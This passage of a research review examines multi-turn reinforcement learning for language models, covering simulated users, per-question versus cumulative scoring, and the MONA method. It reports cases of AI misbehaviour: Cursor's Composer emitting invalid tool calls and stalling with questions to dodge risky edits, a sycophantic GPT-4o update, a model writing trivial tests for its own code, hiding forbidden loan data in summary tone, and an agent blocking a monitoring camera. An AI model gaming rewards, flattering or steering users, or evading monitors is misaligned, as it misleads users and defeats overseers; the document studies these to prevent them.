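Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as 10 steps, but training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with runs of one or two steps. They concluded that their method was not good enough at optimising over longer conversations, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve. That may be right, but these runs are not enough to determine whether it is.

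### How simulated users differ from people

Language models are convenient substitutes for users in training, but they do not behave like typical users. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report that an agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users, but between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. Those models are unusually cooperative customers because developers train them to be helpful and explicit. When two smaller pretrained models played the user, the success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. Models built to simulate users came closer to the real rate, with errors of at most 10.3 points.

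In other tasks, people can be more helpful than GPT-4o. When Qian and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with human users in two games, their 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 on story puzzles, and from 0.61 to 0.78 when guessing what the user was thinking of. GPT-4o typically gave answers like "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as cooperative and offered hints.

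These errors affect what a model learns about steering users, because the simulator determines how each reply changes the next message. If simulated users patiently answer every clarifying question, a model may learn to ask more than real people would tolerate. A model will not learn that flattering real users increases its reward if the simulated users never respond to flattery.

Phan and colleagues trained their own simulator to imitate 13 habits that people show in real conversations, such as hiding the standards they use to judge an answer, gradually changing what they want, and refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 across nine simulators that neither group had trained with. This shows that the training carries over to other simulated users, but not that the simulator reproduces how weeks of flattery would affect a person.

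### A coding agent that put off risky edits

Developers can avoid these errors by training on interactions with real customers. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor did this in 2026 with Composer, its coding model. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests that the new version is not significantly worse before releasing it. Each cycle takes about five hours.

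Cursor tested the results on users of Composer 1.5. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Better coding would explain the first two changes, but a model that avoided difficult edits could also annoy users less and have more of its remaining edits kept. Interpreting these measures therefore requires knowing how much work the model attempts.

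Composer learned to avoid work that might lower its score. To act on a user's files, it has to issue commands called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make an invalid one on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

The other case was harder to spot because asking clarifying questions is often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward asking was always the safer choice. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened. It noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised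 the behaviour.

An example with invented numbers shows why this does not require planning. Suppose an accepted edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1 point, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking a question is better by 0.2 even if the user never replies. Per-question scoring would teach a model to ask questions in this case, just as cumulative scoring might.

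Jackson and colleagues write that Composer recognised it would not be punished for unwritten code. Their evidence is the change in its behaviour, which could also come from training that reinforced whatever had scored well. The case is good evidence that a model trained on live users can learn to avoid scored work, but it is not evidence that Composer planned over later turns. For that, researchers would need to see it accept a lower score now in return for a higher one later, for example by asking users an unwelcome question because their replies would make the next edit safer. They could also train one copy with credit for later turns and another without it, then compare how often each asks questions.

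Cursor's developers argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users trying to get something done will notice it. This is plausible for code that doesn't work, but less reassuring when users like the behaviour that developers want to prevent. Cursor also expects feedback to take longer. Users now typically respond within an hour of an edit, but they may respond to agents working in the background only every few hours. That would lengthen the scoring window and give each action more ways to influence its own score.

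### Ratings and returning users

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was sycophantic, a fault that users liked. In its longer account of the episode, OpenAI explains that adding a reward for thumbs-up ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

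In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a news report quoted in a reader's online notes, describes a related training method known inside the company as "local user preference optimization". The method used people's choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day.

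Flattery can earn a thumbs-up or win such a comparison immediately, so a system can learn to flatter without being rewarded for later turns. The company looked at usage patterns when testing new versions, but nothing in its longer account indicates that it trained the model directly on whether people came back.

Feedback collected over a longer period might reveal flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But if developers measure success by whether people return, they also reward the system for getting them to return. Pinterest already rewards its recommender for later engagement, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026).

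The developers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, have used a similar signal to train a conversational system. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a model that reads a completed conversation and predicts the probability that the user will return. This prediction is one part of a combined score, and the developers stress that retention is not the objective. They argue that people have to return to benefit, and cite an association between greater use of Ash and larger improvements on a standard depression questionnaire.

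The argument is reasonable for someone who would otherwise give up after one session. But the association does not show that more use caused the improvement, since people who feel better may be more willing to continue. Also, if someone has recovered and is unlikely to return because they no longer need the chatbot, their final conversation gets the same low retention score as one that drove a user away.

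## What per-question scoring costs

Scoring each reply separately removes the gain from steering later messages, but also the gain from asking a useful question. Suppose an official asks the ministry's system how much grain "the north" needs, which is equally likely to mean the northern province or the northern district of the capital. If the system guesses, it expects to score 0.5, and the official takes the figure and leaves. If it asks which one the official means, it scores 0 for that reply and expects 0.9 for the next, so per-question scoring favors guessing even though asking has the higher expected total. The system could also steer the official to an easier question by saying that figures for the north are unreliable and offering last year's national total, which is easy to look up.

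| Reply | Expected score now | Expected score on the next turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess which north | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| Ask which north | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Offer the national total instead | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Guessing scores highest under per-question scoring. Under cumulative scoring, asking the clarifying question scores higher than guessing if the discount factor is above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. But offering an easier figure scores the same as asking, because both replies get their whole advantage over the guess from the continuation value, the same term that rewarded the overstated rain forecast. A developer who sees only the total can't tell whether the system found out what the official wanted or talked them out of it. To tell, they have to check whether the second score is for an answer to the original request.

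The advantage of asking also depends on what happens after a wrong guess. If the official could correct the system and then get an answer worth 0.9, guessing would total 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, more than asking would. Cumulative scoring therefore favours a clarifying question only when wrong guesses lose a lot of reward or are hard to correct.

### Training on simulated conversations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, trained a model with a reward that looks ahead. They define the "multiturn-aware reward" of a reply *m* as

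E[R(conversation so far + m + later turns | g)]

where *g* is the user's goal and R scores the conversation as a whole. To estimate this, another language model plays a user who has the goal but starts with vague requests. The method continues the conversation from each candidate reply for up to a fixed number of turns, usually two, and averages the scores of three such continuations. The score R has three parts: how well the result meets the goal, a penalty for length, and a rating of engagement from a judge model.

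They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to help users write documents, write code and solve maths problems. They compared it with the untuned model, both with and without a prompt to ask questions. The table shows the untuned model with the prompt, which usually did better than without it, and the version of the trained model that produced the headline results.

| Task | Task score, prompted | Task score, trained | Interactivity, prompted | Interactivity, trained |
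|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a target text) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code (percentage that passes tests) | 11.0 | 13.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths (percentage correct) | 12.5 | 16.5 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

On average, the trained model scored 18.5% higher than the best baseline on the tasks and 46.3% higher on interactivity. These are relative gains, and the task scores rose by only 2 to 4 points. The trained model solved 33 of 200 maths problems instead of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

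The interactivity figure is weaker evidence. It comes from a judge model instructed to give top marks to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions, and the training reward already included a rating for engagement. The average is also slightly too high, because the gain on maths seems to have been calculated from the untuned model's 44 instead of the prompted model's 46. With 46, the average gain would be about 44%.

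A study with 201 people avoids the problems of simulated users and model judges. Each participant wrote a document over at least eight exchanges with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the untuned model. Some participants complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

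The study still doesn't show that looking ahead caused the improvement, because neither baseline had further training, and almost any training on these tasks might have helped. The trained model also learned from conversations in which the stronger GPT-4o played the assistant, so it may have improved partly by imitating GPT-4o.

### Changing only the horizon

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues better isolates the effect of the horizon. On the document task, they trained some versions with immediate rewards and others with rewards that looked one, two or three turns ahead. One of the immediate rewards had the same three parts as the look-ahead reward, so the two differed only in horizon. The look-ahead versions produced documents closer to the target, used fewer tokens and scored higher on interactivity. Longer windows generally worked better, but the researchers settled on two turns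 to limit the amount of simulation. Every version in this comparison was trained, so the objection about baselines doesn't apply, but the comparison covers only one task.

In a coding example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without saying which method to use. One reply supplies code with several steps the user didn't ask for, and the other asks a clarifying question about the user's preferences. A judge's rating of helpfulness favours the code. A score based only on the task gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the clarifying question contains no code. With the length penalty and the engagement rating added, the score slightly favours the clarifying question. When the score covers the next two or three turns, it strongly favours the clarifying question, because the user's answer leads to a correct program.

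An earlier paper, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024), compared two ways of ranking the same candidate questions. One used a reward model trained on preferences between single replies. The other simulated how users would reply and checked whether each user then got the answer they wanted. The researchers trained three models with each ranking and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, many of them ambiguous. Accuracy, measured by F1 (which penalises both wrong and missing answers), was higher with the ranking by outcome for all three models, at 32.8 compared with 28.3 for the first, 36.5 compared with 30.9 for the second, and 33.9 compared with 29.5 for the third.

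The outcome ranking also used the correct answers, which the reward model did not use, so better information may explain part of the gain. These models asked a question every time, so the comparison covers which question to ask but not whether to ask one.

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with two rewards for each question. An immediate reward counted the missing details that the question drew out of a simulated user, and a look-ahead reward estimated how complete the final answer would be. When they removed the look-ahead reward, the F1 score of the final answers fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on requests with an unclear goal, and from 0.67 to 0.60 on requests that also lacked details. The number of details gained per question hardly changed. A model can therefore learn to ask questions that draw out missing details from the immediate reward alone, and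 the look-ahead reward mainly helps it choose the questions that matter most for the answer.

### Whether training on single replies makes models passive

Many language models rarely ask questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues took real requests to a commercial assistant, removed information from them and gave them to seven models. None asked for clarification on more than 11% of the vague requests. GPT-5.4 asked about 1.6% of requests with an unclear goal and 10.8% of those that also lacked details. Prompting one model to ask raised its rate on unclear goals from 1.6% to 38.4%, but it also asked about 42.8% of complete requests. After training with both rewards, the same model asked about 88.4% of requests with unclear goals and 5.2% of complete ones.

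The researchers blame training that rewards direct answers, but the test setting matters too. In their test, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked clarifying questions in response to fewer than 4% of vague requests. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model averaged 1.4 questioning turns per conversation in a test that allowed up to five and included only requests whose wording made the ambiguity visible. So a model that seldom asks by default may still be able to ask when the need is obvious.

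Comparing models before and after training gives better evidence about the cause. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer maths problems in one attempt, then told it to try again whenever it was wrong. In about 70% of the cases where it failed five times, it gave the same wrong answer every time. They also compared published models before and after single-turn reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were new fell in every case, from 38.0% to 15.4% for one small model and from 57.6% to 51.7% for a larger one trained by another method. Training over several attempts at the same problem, with smaller rewards for later successes, improved multi-turn accuracy by up to 14%.

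*ICPO* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change when problems lacked necessary information. After training on single maths answers, models were more likely to attempt a solution instead of asking for what was missing. Their accuracy still rose in conversations that supplied the information gradually, from 17.0% to 26.1% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 35.4% to 47.2% for one with 7 billion. The researchers attribute this to better mathematical ability. So single-turn training can make a model both more passive and more useful in conversation.

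Early guesses do more harm if the model can't recover from them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. For example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later says how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The models often tried to answer before they had the facts, then relied too heavily on those attempts. In the grain example, asking for clarification is better than guessing if the answer after a corrected wrong guess would score less than 0.8.

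Newer models have the same problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports that all five models it tested did worse when instructions arrived gradually, and that models that did better on complete instructions were not necessarily more robust. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), accuracy fell by up to about 30% when users revised their requests. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used dialogues based on real patients' questions, and GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Harder follow-up questions might explain part of that drop.

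Developers can recover much of the lost performance without rewarding replies for later scores, so per-question scoring does not explain all of these losses. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a growing gap between what users mean and how the model interprets them. When another component rewrote the user's messages more explicitly, the model recovered a substantial part of the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher saw all the information in a single message, and the student learned to match its behaviour after seeing the same information in pieces. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

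Per-question scoring can also reward a clarifying question directly. Wang, Mu and colleagues removed one or two conditions from maths problems and gave a reward of 1 to any reply that did not attempt an answer, such as a request for clarification. Accuracy in multi-turn conversations rose from 26.1% to 32.8% for the smaller model and from 47.2% to 55.4% for the larger one, compared with ordinary single-turn training. (The paper's headline gain of 75% matches the comparison with the untrained models. Over ordinary training, the gains are 26% and 17%.)

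In the grain example, an AI scored per question would ask if it got more than 0.5 in immediate credit for asking. The weakness of Wang, Mu and colleagues' reward is that a flat refusal earns as much as a good question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead grades each question by how well it draws out the missing fact, and adds a final bonus that depends on whether asking was appropriate. Both methods need training examples in which developers already know that something is missing. In other cases, an overseer would have to judge how useful a question is likely to be.

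### Adding scores within one task

A compromise is to add up scores within one user's task but never across tasks. The clarifying question about the north would get credit for the grain figure that follows, but not for anything the official asks afterwards.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a simple version of this scheme. A shopper refers to an object in a scene, and the model has to identify it. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. The model can ask at most three questions, and the episode ends when it answers. With two equally likely objects, guessing has an expected reward of 0, while asking a question that identifies the object and then answering earns 0.9. If only one object fits, asking a question lowers the reward from 1 to 0.9. A model scored per question would guess between two objects, because the question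 earns −0.1. With three or more equally likely objects it would ask, but only because guessing then has an expected reward of about −0.33 or lower.

For the ministry, this scheme would remove the reward for making tomorrow's requests easier or bringing the official back, as long as each task's score is final before the next task begins. But it would give no credit for actions that help only with later tasks, such as requesting a repair to the river gauge.

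The system could still earn reward through some steering within the task, such as offering the national total instead of the figure for the north. If the official rates the exchange by their satisfaction at the end, this may earn 0.9. If the ministry compares the final answer with what the official originally wanted, it earns nothing, while the clarifying question still leads to 0.9. Developers can make this comparison in simulations because they write the user's goal before the conversation starts. Real users rarely record their goals in advance, and a vague request doesn't reveal which reading they meant.

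People also change their minds for good reasons. Zhang, Bao and colleagues note that shoppers' preferences may emerge or change during a conversation, which their test doesn't capture. If developers score the system against the user's original goal, they penalise it for helping the user find a better one. If they let the user revise the goal, the system can gain by talking the user into an easier one, so someone would have to judge whether it had informed the user or pressured them.

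If users rate every reply and developers add up the ratings, the system may also score higher by making the task longer. Giving the task a single score and deducting points for each question removes this advantage. Ta and colleagues' test deducts points for the length of the assistant's messages and for questions that don't help. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 identified what the user meant about equally often, in 79.5% and 79.3% of conversations. But Llama 4 Scout averaged 2.1 questioning turns and scored 0.44 overall, while GPT-4.1 averaged 1.2 and scored 0.66.

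Penalising length may not be enough if the reward also favours engagement. Wu and colleagues trained a model with a reward that did both. On a separate set of questions, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The model may have misjudged which questions were clear, but a reward for engagement weakens the incentive to correct that error.

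Questions can also help a system manipulate the user. In the therapy experiments by Williams and colleagues, a second turn helped the model work out which users would reward harmful encouragement. Adding up the scores within a task would reward the first turn for drawing out those clues. Zhang, Bao and colleagues warn that systems trained to ask questions could collect personal information they don't need, and recommend limiting what these systems may ask for.

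Developers also have to decide where a task ends, and the system may be able to influence this. After giving the grain figure, it might offer to put last year's figures in a table. If the official accepts and the table counts as part of the same task, the system gets another easy score. Developers can prevent this by fixing the number of turns in advance or by scoring only the original request.

A system has less opportunity to steer questions during a short task than during a long one. The grain request takes two turns, so the system has little chance to change what the official wants. If the ministry treated managing the whole winter's grain supply as one task, the system could gain from steering any question until spring, just as it could under cumulative scoring.

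## Using an overseer's foresight in place of future reward

Adding up scores within a task gives no credit for the request to repair the river gauge, but an overseer could reward the request on the day it is made, based on how much they expect the repair to improve later forecasts. Nothing that happened to the gauge afterwards would change that reward.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is a training method of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it for AI systems that might learn plans too complicated for people to check.

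### The objective

Under cumulative scoring, the system picks the answer that maximises r(h, a) + γV(h, a), where V is the continuation value. In the same notation, MONA maximises

r(h, a) + A(h, a)

The new term, A, is the approval reward, an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how much the answer will improve what comes later. Unlike V, A depends only on what the overseer expects, not on how later questions turn out. Developers record the system's behaviour as usual, split each recording into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on each step separately.

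An overseer's approval can distinguish between replies that earn the same total reward, as the clarifying question and the offer of last year's national total did when the official asked about "the north". If the overseer gives the clarifying question an approval of 0.8 and the other replies 0, the system asks the question. This works only if the overseer recognises that offering the national total avoids the request.

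The overseer must therefore judge how useful an answer will be to the official, which is different from predicting the system's later scores. In the rain example, an overseer who predicted those scores perfectly would recreate cumulative scoring without discounting, and the system would overstate the rain.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the later total reward that the best possible policy would expect, training one step at a time finds a policy with the highest total. They also prove that if the approval equals the later total that an expert would expect after taking over, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. One-step training therefore need not make a system less capable. But both results concern the measured reward, so if steering earns the highest total, the approval in the first result rewards steering.

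Approval can also undo the work of a proper scoring rule. Suppose the overseer finds severe warnings useful, and the approval rises by *k* for each unit of the reported probability *p*. If the true probability is *q*, the part of the expected reward that depends on the report is

kp − (p − q)²

This is highest at p = q + k/2. An overseer who adds only 0.02 for every ten percentage points (so k is 0.2) gets forecasts that are ten points too high. The ministry could prevent this by using only the scoring rule to reward the probability and applying the overseer's approval only to the rest of the answer, such as the request for a gauge or a suggestion about what to ask next.

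In 2014, before MONA, Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, which would estimate how highly an overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then take the action with the highest expected rating. Such an agent acts only in ways that look good to both itself and the overseer, so its decisions are limited by whichever of them is less able. Christiano thought this design would fail more gently than one that pursues a goal. If the overseer were careless, for example, the agent would be half-hearted rather than work hard towards the wrong goal. Farquhar and colleagues draw on this proposal and add the immediate reward, a training procedure and experiments.

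### Easy tests for its own code

In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the ten tests it passed, minus a small penalty for long code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told Gemini to act like a bad programmer.

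Writing easy tests is a form of question steering, because the first answer makes the second task easier. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the program's score counted towards the reward for writing the tests. MONA used the same scores but rewarded test-writing only according to the tests' own grade, which served as the approval reward.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions of the model wrote better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word in a text, the ordinarily trained model tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA model also tested sentences, single letters and a blank space. By about 500 steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it checked only that the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 stayed the same,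 and its program returned any list unchanged.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. Ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but its programs did worse on good tests kept out of training. In a second two-step experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to use information it should have ignored, and MONA did not.

Both methods graded the tests as a separate step, but this did not prevent cheating when the developers then added the grades together. The grader gave easy tests full marks, so MONA's success did not depend on anyone noticing the trick.

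However, this grade gave the model no reason to write demanding tests either, and demanding tests are easier to get wrong. The variety in the MONA model's tests probably came from habits it had before the experiment. If it had started out writing trivial tests, training on this grade would have done little to stop it. Similarly, an oracle trained with MONA could keep a habit of prompting easy questions unless the overseer gave lower approval to answers that did so.

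A further experiment, with two agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training across the whole series to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but ended up bidding to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect the training set-up was too complicated. Training does not always find a gain that spans several steps.

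### A box in front of the camera

To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a small simulated world that Armstrong devised in 2015. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 moves, and an episode lasts at most 50, so the agent earns more in total by blocking the camera whenever it has time to.

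The researchers based the approval on how well a policy that delivers exactly one box would do from each position. They then added random noise to imitate a worse overseer. They also varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action before the approval takes over. MONA has a horizon of one.

With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one did what the designers wanted, and longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, short-horizon agents were more likely to fail at the task, so they needed a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, the agent could still perform well without blocking the camera at some horizon.

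Without approval, the agents could learn the task only with a longer horizon. But MONA was better at avoiding blocking with no approval than with very noisy approval. So if the main concern is cheating, an overseer's poor foresight can be worse than none.

MONA also corrected an agent that blocked the camera every time at the start of training, so the method can remove this behaviour as well as keep agents from discovering it. But this result depended on approval calculated from the intended behaviour, and the graders in the coding experiment had no such standard for judging test coverage.

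### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could try to improve their foresight by finding out what an answer leads to. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the ministry.

| How the overseer judges Monday's answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the work personally | Rejects good plans that the overseer could not carry out |
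| Predicts how useful the answer will be if the system continues | Rejects good plans that the overseer cannot follow |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | Forecasters may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from steering |
| Finishes the work personally in a simulation | The answer may nudge the overseer into completing a harmful plan |
| Lets the system finish the work in a simulation | Rewards any steering that succeeds in the simulation |
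| Waits for the real result and credits it to Monday | Recreates cumulative scoring |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used approval of that kind.

Another experiment based approval on the result of playing the task forward. In the loan task, the trained model summarised an application, and a frozen model (one that training no longer changed) made the decision from the summary. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The trained model learned to convey the forbidden information by varying the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions changed accordingly.

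Because the second model was frozen, the trained model could not gain by coordinating with its later self. But the approval depended on how the frozen model responded to the summary, so the trained model could still gain by influencing that response.

The ministry would have the same problem if it calculated approval using a simulated official and a frozen copy of its forecaster. An overstated rain forecast would lead the simulated official to ask the easier granary question, so the later score would again reward the misreport, even though the frozen copy answered every question honestly. The look-ahead reward that Wu and colleagues used to teach clarifying questions has the same weakness because it scores simulated later turns.

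It is less clear whether the overseer should see an action's immediate result. In a discussion of MONA for computer-using agents, one of the researchers recommended showing it, because doing so seemed safe and would catch simple errors such as clicking the wrong link. But for an oracle, the immediate result may be the official's next question. An overseer who sees that question before rating Monday's answer may rate the answer higher because the question looks easy, or lower because the question looks unhelpful. Showing the overseer only whether the official understood the answer would be less risky.

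Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, set out to measure how the source of approval affects cheating. Heath started with the original researchers' released data, in which the agent given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA and ideal approval blocked the camera in 0.0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath confirmed these figures from the released data, not with a new full-length training run.

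Heath then replaced the ideal approval with noisy, deliberately wrong and learned versions. The learned overseer consisted of two simple statistical models trained on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of cheating. The approval was the difference between the two. In the best run with an overseer of this kind, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and did neither the rest of the time.

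This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath acknowledges that longer training might bring back either competence or cheating. The experiments also cover only part of the range from an overseer's own judgement to the real outcome, because Heath left approval from simulated results, where the loan experiment found the failure, for later work.

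### What the method gives up

MONA loses some good strategies along with the bad ones. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance, so a system trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. A MONA system can still outdo people by working faster or on a larger scale, or by finding a new strategy and explaining it well enough to win approval.

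The loss is worthwhile only if the measured reward is unreliable. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When an oracle gives strange advice that earns high ratings, people may be unable to tell whether the advice is brilliant or the ratings are wrong.

Developers would also notice MONA's drawbacks more easily than its benefits, because a MONA system usually scores lower on the measure that ordinary training maximises, while the cheating it avoids may be invisible. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where developers cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitors to catch them all.

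MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In some coding runs, Farquhar and colleagues found programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty for long code outweighed the reward for doing this. MONA also would not stop the ministry's system from publishing a bread forecast that comes true because it sets off panic buying.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step cheating is usually less dangerous because one action offers fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation, is less likely to lead to unfamiliar situations and has a limited effect on the world. They expect such cheating to produce useless behaviour more often than harmful behaviour. Their argument seems reasonable for a click or a line of code, but less so for advice that persuades an official to cancel a convoy.

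The system also has an incentive to persuade the overseer. If it can explain why its answer is useful, the overseer can approve good ideas they would otherwise have missed, but the system can also gain from a misleading explanation. One commenter worried that training would produce actions that look good to the overseer and accomplish nothing. One of the researchers replied that an overseer can often correct a mistake at the next step. For example, if the overseer wrongly approves clicking on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, they can then approve going back.

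That reply applies to mistakes that are visible and easy to undo. For harder cases, another commenter suggested that AI systems debate each step before a person judges it, and that the person mark down any step they do not understand, even if it is correct. This would make persuasion harder, but the person would also reject more good steps.

### How large a step can be

MONA prevents planning across steps, so its protection depends on what counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the system receives a reward or a response that could affect what it does next. For an oracle, the natural step is one answer, but an answer can be very long. If the system writes a complete plan for the winter's grain supply and the official carries it out without asking another question, all the planning takes place within one step.

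Several forecasts in one answer can cause the same problem. Suppose the ministry asks for a daily bulletin that forecasts both the rain and whether the convoy will arrive on time, and trains the system on the sum of the two scores. If the system overstates the rain, the official cancels the convoy, which makes its non-arrival certain and raises the expected total score from 1.51 to 1.67. This happens even though the episode contains only one answer. To prevent it, the ministry would have to train each forecast on its own score and also stop the rain forecast from affecting the convoy before the convoy forecast is scored.

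Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable damage. A weak system might take long steps safely, but a much more capable one might need very short steps, and nobody knows how short. Very small steps are also a problem, since an overseer can say little about the value of a single word or click. In the discussion of computer-using agents, the researcher who defended MONA suggested that a step could contain perhaps 100 actions if each is only a click or so.

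Developers can also keep the steps small and count rewards over a few of them, as in the grid experiment. A fixed window gives the rewards inside it full or nearly full weight and excludes later ones, whereas a discount factor gradually reduces the weight of more distant rewards. The ministry could use a window of two questions, so that a clarifying question gets credit for the answer that follows.

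Scores beyond the cut-off can still affect training indirectly. With a two-question window, Wednesday's score does not count towards Monday's answer, but it does help to train Tuesday's answer. This can change how the system behaves on Tuesday, and therefore Tuesday's score, which does count towards Monday's answer. Farquhar and colleagues find these effects hard to predict, though they expect them to be less harmful than optimising directly for the later reward.

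The safe length of a window also depends on the shortest harmful plan. When the grid was changed so that the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, up to three, longer horizons remained safe. The researchers could check this because they had designed the trick. The ministry would have to choose its window without knowing how many questions it takes to steer an official.
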